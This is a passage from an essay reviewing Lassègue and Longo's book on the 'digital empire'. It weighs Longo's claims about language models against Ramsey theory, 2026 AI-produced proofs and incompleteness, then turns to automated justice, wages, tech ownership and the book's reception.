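In Longo's view, optimisation over text yields averages, a sort of mechanised common sense. By contrast, a jazz singer who changes a few notes of a standard takes a risk in front of an audience, and the emotion and the risk shape what she invents. Astronomers who adopted the Sun's perspective also took a risk, and Longo stresses that they could not have deduced that perspective from the data. He says people may find meaning in a model's output, just as they find elephants in clouds.

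His description makes a model sound like a network of existing sentences with some randomness added. But a trained network also assigns probabilities to sentences nobody has written, using relations it has learned among words. It is fair to ask whether these relations are more than coincidences in the data, a question Longo had approached earlier with the computer scientist Cristian Calude.

### Patterns that size alone produces

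In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, announced that enough data would make theory unnecessary. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, answered him with Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large collection. Suppose the numbers from 1 to 8 are coloured red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue. No three equally spaced numbers have the same colour. But if a ninth number is added, three will match: 1, 5 and 9 if it is red, or 7, 8 and 9 if it is blue. Every other colouring of nine numbers with two colours also contains such a triple, even one chosen by tossing coins, so finding one is no evidence of how the colours were chosen. Calude and Longo conclude that very large databases must contain arbitrary correlations, and that most correlations in them are spurious.

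They also doubt that one can predict a complicated system by waiting for it to return to a past state. The average wait for a state to recur is the inverse of its probability, so if ten independent quantities must each return to a given tenth of their range, the wait averages ten billion steps.

"More data" here can mean more variables or more observations of the same variables. Adding variables produces more false discoveries. A thousand unrelated variables form 499,500 pairs, and a test with a one-in-a-thousand false positive rate will flag about 500 of them. With more observations, accidental correlations shrink, typically to around 0.1 with a hundred observations and around 0.01 with ten thousand. For series too irregular to compress, *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a bound under which the probability of a strong accidental correlation falls exponentially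 with length, but series that follow simple trends remain prone to such correlations.

Ramsey theory can even help to sort the patterns. For example, any six people include at least two groups of three who are all acquaintances or all strangers. *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data* (2017) uses a formula for such minimum numbers of patterns to work out when some of the observed patterns must have an explanation other than the size of the data. Calude and Longo don't reject data science. Their result is a good answer to Anderson, but it is a much weaker objection to a language model that succeeds on new problems, because a pattern that merely reflects the size of the old data wouldn't help to solve them.

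### Proofs by machines

Longo's picture of averaging fits a model that has only learned to predict text. Since 2024 developers have also trained leading models at length on problems whose answers a program can check. A model might write sixteen solutions to one problem, of which two are right. If right solutions score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 1/8, so each right solution is 7/8 above the average and each wrong one 1/8 below it. Training then makes the steps of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. A line of reasoning that is rare in the original text can become the model's usual one because it leads to right answers. Longo could still call this optimisation towards a goal that people have set, but this training no longer pulls the model towards average opinion.

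Longo also wrote that language models cannot produce the proofs by contradiction that classical logic requires, a claim anyone can check. The proof that √2 is irrational is a mild case, since it only shows that an assumption is false. Classical logic also lets a mathematician prove a statement by refuting its denial, or by assuming that either the statement or its denial must hold. The second method can show, for example, that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. The proof doesn't establish which case is true, so intuitionist logicians, who require a specific example, reject it.

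Longo relied on Reinhard Oldenburg's 2023 paper *Limitations of and Lessons from the Learning of Large Language Models*, which uses a known correspondence between proofs and programs. Intuitionistic proofs correspond to programs that a computer can handle piece by piece, while classical proofs link distant parts of the text. Oldenburg argued that language models could not learn such links because they look at relatively short sequences. One reviewer objected in 2024 that the idea "is not proved", and another asked about models that store their reasoning in external memory. A third, evidently Longo, recommended publication but asked for numerical estimates of the limit.

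The claim was wrong. Current chatbots can write out both proofs above, though they may have memorised them. The mathematics of 2026 is better evidence against Longo's reason, which was that the necessary chains of connections are too long for a model.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in September the company's AI agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down. A fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents worked at once, sent one another 2.7 million messages and found the proof after 88 hours. A second model took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's main library uses classical logic freely. The fluid in these equations is continuous, so a system that rewrites discrete marks has proved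 a deep theorem about the kind of object Longo contrasts with the digital.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the main idea to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his work with Diego Córdoba. They stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up, but the force this required wasn't smooth. The agents supplied the missing step. OpenAI's staff steered the agents by moving them to the most promising problem and passing insights between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

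Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the same approach on a related problem, with help from several companies' models. Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work. At first the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Live Science, it later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

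Human guidance had less of a role in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "x or not-y or z". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts, about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables. Most computer scientists believed that the exponent had to grow in proportion to n. In October a Claude model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly. It had no human input, though researchers later helped with the presentation. The paper's references include work on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system with no obvious connection to 3-SAT.

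One result constructs a flow and the other an algorithm, so neither main idea depends on contradiction. But both results required long, connected arguments that existed in no database. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had already praised an earlier Claude result as an advance in "creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison 2026).

### What would count as evidence

The proofs of 2026 don't refute Longo's broader claim that new meaning needs a history and a body that acts in space. The people and AI systems that wrote them used concepts that people had developed over centuries, and Longo can say that the meaning came from those concepts. His comparison with clouds does look worse, because a person can ask an AI for a particular proof and have a computer check it, which isn't possible with the shapes people see in clouds.

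If meaning is bodily by definition, no machine's achievement could count against the claim, but the claim also doesn't predict what machines will be unable to do. Longo's examples suggest the prediction that machines will not find new perspectives like the Sun-centred system. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a suitable test, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. Success would be strong evidence against Longo, but one failure would prove little because a better model might succeed. It would be evidence for Longo if models kept failing tests of this kind while improving at set problems, especially if robots with bodies and long memories then succeeded.

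A 2020 experiment comes close to his own example. Raban Iten, Tony Metger and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated observations to predict where the Sun and Mars would appear from Earth. Its internal variables came to represent the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. But much of the discovery came from the researchers' choice to design the network to find two variables that change at a constant rate.

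Longo also appeals to the incompleteness theorems of the 1930s. He takes them to show that mathematics is a continual invention of concepts rather than deduction from fixed axioms. Goodstein's theorem illustrates this. It concerns sequences made by writing a number in powers of 2, with the exponents also written this way, then replacing every 2 by 3 and subtracting 1, then replacing every 3 by 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the sequence goes to 26, then 41, and keeps growing for an enormous number of steps, yet every such sequence ends at 0. The usual axioms of arithmetic are not enough to prove this, and the standard proof uses infinite numbers. But the set theory that contains these numbers is also a formal system, and a machine can work in it as well as a person can.

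The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose went further and argued that people can see that a Gödel sentence is true even when a given machine cannot prove it. The standard objection, from Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel showed only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. The machine can prove that conditional statement too. To know that the sentence itself is true, a person would have to know that the system is consistent, which people have no general method for knowing. Incompleteness therefore does not separate people from machines. Longo gave part of the reason in a reply to the biologist Antoine Danchin, who had looked to Gödel for the source of creativity in DNA. Longo replied that a program can write down the unprovable sentence, add it to the axioms and repeat this indefinitely.

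## Law, democracy and the book's reception

In the last two chapters of *L'empire numérique*, Lassègue and Longo turn to whether people should leave jobs to machines in law, politics and work, which is a different question from whether machines can do them. The word "empire" was not in the title of their draft, and they don't define it in the introduction, where the closest phrase is the "techno-scientific hegemony" of the digital. In French, *empire* can mean a state that rules over others, but it can also mean sway, as in *sous l'empire de la colère*, under the influence of anger. The second sense fits better. Longo uses the phrase "digital empire" when he asks why so many people with no stake in the AI business look forward to machines cleverer than themselves. Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) has a different subject, comparing American, Chinese and European regulation.

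The book links writing to power through delegation. A program rewrites characters without regard to their meaning, so people can hand over to it much of what they do in writing. According to the summary of the book in Inalco's round-table invitation, *IA, société et sciences de la culture* (2025), this leaves people with an intense feeling of dispossession and feeds fantasies that serve financial interests more often than the common good. Law is an obvious place to test the argument because so much of it consists of written rules. Lassègue had already argued in a judicial journal, in *L’Intelligence artificielle, technologie de la vision numérique du monde* (2019), that the aim of AI is to confirm the alphabetic and numerical view of the world that computing spread.

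### Law without a courtroom

Lassègue developed the legal side of the argument with Antoine Garapon, a magistrate. Their book *Justice digitale* came out in 2018, two years after a French law provided for the open publication of court decisions. Companies could use these decisions to build software that predicts the outcome of a new dispute by comparing it with old ones.

Garapon and Lassègue discuss the robot judge, a program that finds the law applicable to a dispute and applies it. They think a fallible human judge is better, though anyone who sees a judgment as a decision computed from evidence and statutes will expect the program to be an improvement. Benisty (2021), in *Varia autour de Justice digitale*, quotes their view that the value of a rule depends on the capacity to suspend it for a higher public interest or to protect fundamental rights. They say that a law that determines everything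 is inhuman.

Self-executing contracts show why someone might need to suspend a rule. CNRS Le Journal's *La justice à l'heure des algorithmes et du big data* gives an example from the legal scholar Primavera De Filippi. Suppose a company uses a smart contract, a program on a shared ledger, to pay its creditors automatically, and then becomes insolvent. Once a court opens insolvency proceedings, French law bars the company from paying its earlier debts so that no creditor gets ahead of the others, but the program keeps making the payments. A programmer could add a condition for insolvency, but De Filippi doubts that anyone could foresee every such case.

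Garapon and Lassègue also think that justice needs a shared place. They regard a trial as a staged event that helps to calm a conflict. In *Le numérique contre le politique* (2021), they connected the loss of such places with the nineteenth-century crisis of geometry. Ba (2025), in *L'Intelligence artificielle et ses dangers au contact du discours et de l'image*, quotes their account of Hilbert, for whom lawfulness came from the mechanical application of rules and no longer from space. Garapon and Lassègue argue that digital legality is likewise losing its ancient tie to space. The French word *légalité* covers both the lawfulness of a geometry and the legality of a contract, which makes the two changes seem more closely related than they are. Hilbert changed what mathematicians accept as a proof, but this did not itself deprive anyone of a court hearing. His work is connected with the courts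 through the computer, which a court can choose whether to use.

A shared place can be lost in quite ordinary ways. The sociologist Benoit Bastard describes in CNRS Le Journal how lawyers in French civil cases used to wait together for half a day for a procedural hearing that took a few minutes. They talked about their cases and sometimes quietly negotiated a settlement. Judges now check the progress of cases online, and these conversations are dying out. Bastard doesn't know whether this is good or bad for justice. He also notes that fixed fines and standard penalties were replacing hearings before computers played much part in the change. This suggests that software met an existing demand for quick, uniform decisions.

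Benisty agrees that people should judge people but thinks Garapon and Lassègue give too much importance to the judge's freedom. In continental Europe, judges mainly apply general rules. He argues that if they could set these rules aside in the name of ever more numerous and vague rights, political power might depend on the whims of a few. Discretion has other drawbacks too. In 2017, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on bail decisions in New York. They estimated that it could reduce missed court dates by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or jail some 40% fewer people with no more missed dates. This was a simulation, but it is a reason not to assume that human judgment is more humane.

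The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt distinguishes computational law, in which the legal effect depends on a computer system, from tools that assist a human decision-maker. She adds that these tools can also influence the outcome, for instance through automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever a machine suggests.

Language models have also made the contrast between executing a rule and interpreting it less clear. Around 2017, when CNRS Le Journal's article appeared, the law professor Bruno Dondero doubted that programs would learn to handle irony, metaphor and allusion in French judgments. Current chatbots handle all three, and can argue for an exception to a statute as readily as for applying it. The case for human judges is therefore stronger if it is based on responsibility. A judge gives reasons in public and answers for them, and the losing side can appeal to other people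 who do the same.

*Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, from the COHUBICOL research project on computational law, independently supports part of the argument. It treats modern law, with its checks and balances, as made possible by the technology of text. Passing a statute or deciding a case changes people's legal position through words, and people can dispute what words mean. But those words don't have to be written in an alphabet. Hammurabi's laws were in cuneiform, and the Tang dynasty's code of 653 was in Chinese characters.

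### Ignorance and wages

Longo extends the argument from courts to knowledge in general. Chris Anderson had declared theory unnecessary, and Longo thinks people now draw a wider conclusion, that they needn't study because a machine will answer every question. He believes this gives ignorance a new prestige and benefits politicians who write short, violent messages, offer no reasoning and ask only that people follow them. He says the richest promoters of the "singularity", the moment when machines are supposed to overtake human intelligence, finance politicians whose slogans remind him of Hitler. He sees an alliance of authoritarian politics and technology in both the United States and China.

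Longo offers little evidence for his interpretation here. Contempt for experts and government by tweet were well established before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so language models can at most have reinforced them. In one example that can be checked, he thinks the publicity for the machine victories over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 taught young players that they were worthless by comparison. But Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of their decisions improved markedly after Lee's defeat, partly because they tried new moves.

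His claim about wages is more plausible. He argues that the "myth of replacement" lets employers pay less, whereas machines that assist workers raise their skills and so their pay. He gives no wage figures, but a simple bargaining model shows how both could happen. Suppose an employer earns €30 an hour from a job, the worker could earn €14 elsewhere, and they split the €16 gain equally. The wage is then €22. If the employer could earn €10 an hour by using a machine instead, only €6 is left to split, and the wage falls to €17. The wage falls even if the machine doesn't exist, as long as the worker believes it does. But if a tool raises the value of the job to €36 and cannot replace the worker, the wage rises to €25.

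The second half of the claim depends on workers getting a share of the gain. Longo cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who holds that AI works best when it helps people. In a study of some 5,000 customer-service agents, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that AI suggestions raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average, and by about a third for beginners. But they measured productivity, and an employer can use a productivity gain to hire fewer people. If a machine can do the job, the threat is real, and explaining the limits of computation won't protect anyone's wage.

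### Writing or ownership

A simpler explanation for much of what Longo describes is that a few companies own the machines. The economist Cédric Durand, in *Où le numérique nous emmène-t-il ?*, argues that big technology companies draw their power from data centres, satellite networks and cloud services, where most data converge and much economic activity is now coordinated. Other businesses depend on these services and must pay what amounts to a tribute. He calls the result technofeudalism, because economic and political power merge as they did under feudal lords. Harribey, reviewing a book on AI and capitalism, likewise describes the rise of digital monopolies that live on rents.

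Durand was replying to the writer Evgeny Morozov, who sees nothing feudal in these companies. Morozov points out that four of them planned to invest $320 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025 and that they compete fiercely on price, like any capitalist firm. Durand answers that net private investment in the euro area, Britain and the United States collapsed after 2008 and has not recovered, while productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. He admits that inequality, finance and government policy also played a part, so these figures don't show that digital tribute caused the slowdown. Both he and Morozov explain the companies' power without referring to how computers write.

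Wikipedia and Facebook both run on strings of 0s and 1s, but they differ in who owns them and how they earn money. Durand makes a similar point about countries. China regulates its technology companies closely and the Communist Party retains power over them, whereas the Trump administration has removed restrictions and given companies such as Palantir a large role in handling government data. Digital writing is the same in both countries, so it can't explain this difference. It could still explain something they have in common, which Longo would say is the authoritarian use of machines.

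Writing's one contribution to monopoly is that copies are exact and cost almost nothing, so a company can serve another million users at little extra expense. The same property, which Lassègue and Longo emphasise, also lets volunteers give software away to everyone. Ownership plays a large part in determining which outcome occurs.

Mechanised law can do harm without any private monopoly. From 2016 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later called Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and draw benefits for the other half. The program would spread the A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, and treat the student as having hidden income while on benefits. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies with employers, but now recipients had to prove the calculation wrong. The scheme made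 demands on hundreds of thousands of people before the government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. Garapon and Lassègue's concern about rules that nobody stops to interpret fits the case much better than Durand's theory does, though ministers and officials had chosen the rule and kept it despite legal warnings.

### Who needs the machines

In one of two qualifications to their criticism, Lassègue and Longo credit mechanisation with helping to make slavery illegitimate, though they add that today's machines also depend on badly paid and often invisible workers. The history is less favourable to machines than this suggests, because they also made abolition harder to achieve in some industries. The cotton gin, patented in 1794, made cotton so profitable that slavery expanded in the American South, where the number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000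 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

The other is their concession to people whose courts are corrupt or failing. Lassègue and Longo, who have always worked in rich countries, call the rule of law a rare privilege and accept that such people may see digital tools as emancipation. This concession weakens their argument about the courtroom more than they acknowledge. India's courts have a backlog of about fifty million cases, and someone who has waited ten years for a hearing may have no realistic prospect of any decision except an automated one.

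### Remedies

In the last chapter, Lassègue and Longo look for ways to rebuild a human world with digital technology. Their topics include interpretation and risk, collaborative games, a new place for law, and digital commons. Longo develops some of these ideas in other writings, where he values people who risk a new interpretation, such as the jazz singer in his example, and prefers cooperation between people and machines to contests between them. He wants critics to attack the alliance between authoritarian politics and technology, and people to develop a new understanding of the world in their dealings with networked machines, starting with the economy. He doesn't name a law, institution or source of funding for either goal.

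More specific versions of these remedies exist. Since 2008, players of the online game Foldit have worked on the shapes of proteins, and in 2011 they found the structure of a viral enzyme that specialists had failed to work out for more than a decade. De Filippi suggests hybrid contracts, in which a program carries out the routine part and professionals judge the rest. Benisty asks whether an AI could decide a case first and a human judge hear the appeal, though automation bias would threaten this arrangement too. Since 1978, French law has barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. The European Union's data protection rules give people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions.

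Commons need rules as well. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. Those that lasted had clear membership, and their users monitored one another and punished violations. Wikipedia has similar arrangements for its editors. A commons for AI would also need very expensive computers, which again raises the question of who owns them.

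Lassègue and Longo also value a shared place in their own work. They say writing together online cannot replace working in the same room, where ideas form and mature. They complain that researchers who can work anywhere end up working all the time and produce narrow results at an industrial pace.

### Reception

The book has had few published responses, and full reviews and translations are hard to find. Most public discussion of it has taken place at events where Lassègue and Longo spoke. Inalco, the Paris institute for languages and civilisations, scheduled a round table for 4 February 2025, six days before heads of state met in the city for a summit on AI. The book was not yet out, and the invitation gave its title as *L'empire du numérique*. Lassègue and Longo were to discuss it and François Rastier's own book on AI with Rastier, a linguist, the sociologist Valérie Beaudouin and the linguist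 Mathieu Valette. The invitation included openly sceptical questions, such as whether the prestige of a superhuman intellect leads to "voluntary servitude" and whether Elon Musk's mission to shrink the American state was compatible with democracy.

Later in 2025 Lassègue and Longo gave a talk, *Le bébé, l'alphabet, l'IA*, with Marie-Claude Bossière, who wrote a book on babies in the digital age. They spoke at a science festival at the École Normale Supérieure, to an audience aged fifteen and over. They began with feeding, when a baby watches its mother's face and the two fall into a common rhythm, and contrasted this with a baby who eats in front of a smartphone. The example makes Longo's idea that meaning begins in the body more concrete. But the danger it illustrates is that the baby or parent is distracted, and a television could distract them just as well.

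Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux (2025) collected twenty contributions in *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, which they launched in January 2026. Longo's chapter contains his claims about ignorance and wages. Lassègue wrote on delegation to machines and the dispossession of the self, and in the same part of the collection Félix Tréguer treats AI as an acceleration of capitalist and bureaucratic domination. The argument about writing therefore appears alongside the one about ownership. Les presses du réel's short notice, *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), praises several contributors but mentions neither Lassègue nor Longo.

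Lassègue's earlier work with Garapon has attracted more scholarly discussion. Lawyers and a computer scientist debated *Justice digitale* at a university study day in November 2018, which led to Benisty's volume. Della Morte's *L'algoritmo in tribunale* (2018) introduced the book to Italian readers that month, and a Cambridge journal published a review, *Justice Digitale* (2019). Ba, a linguist in Dakar, was still building on Garapon and Lassègue's idea of lost space in July 2025, four months after *L'empire numérique* came out. He applies it to faked images and to the hatred that spread on Facebook against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar.
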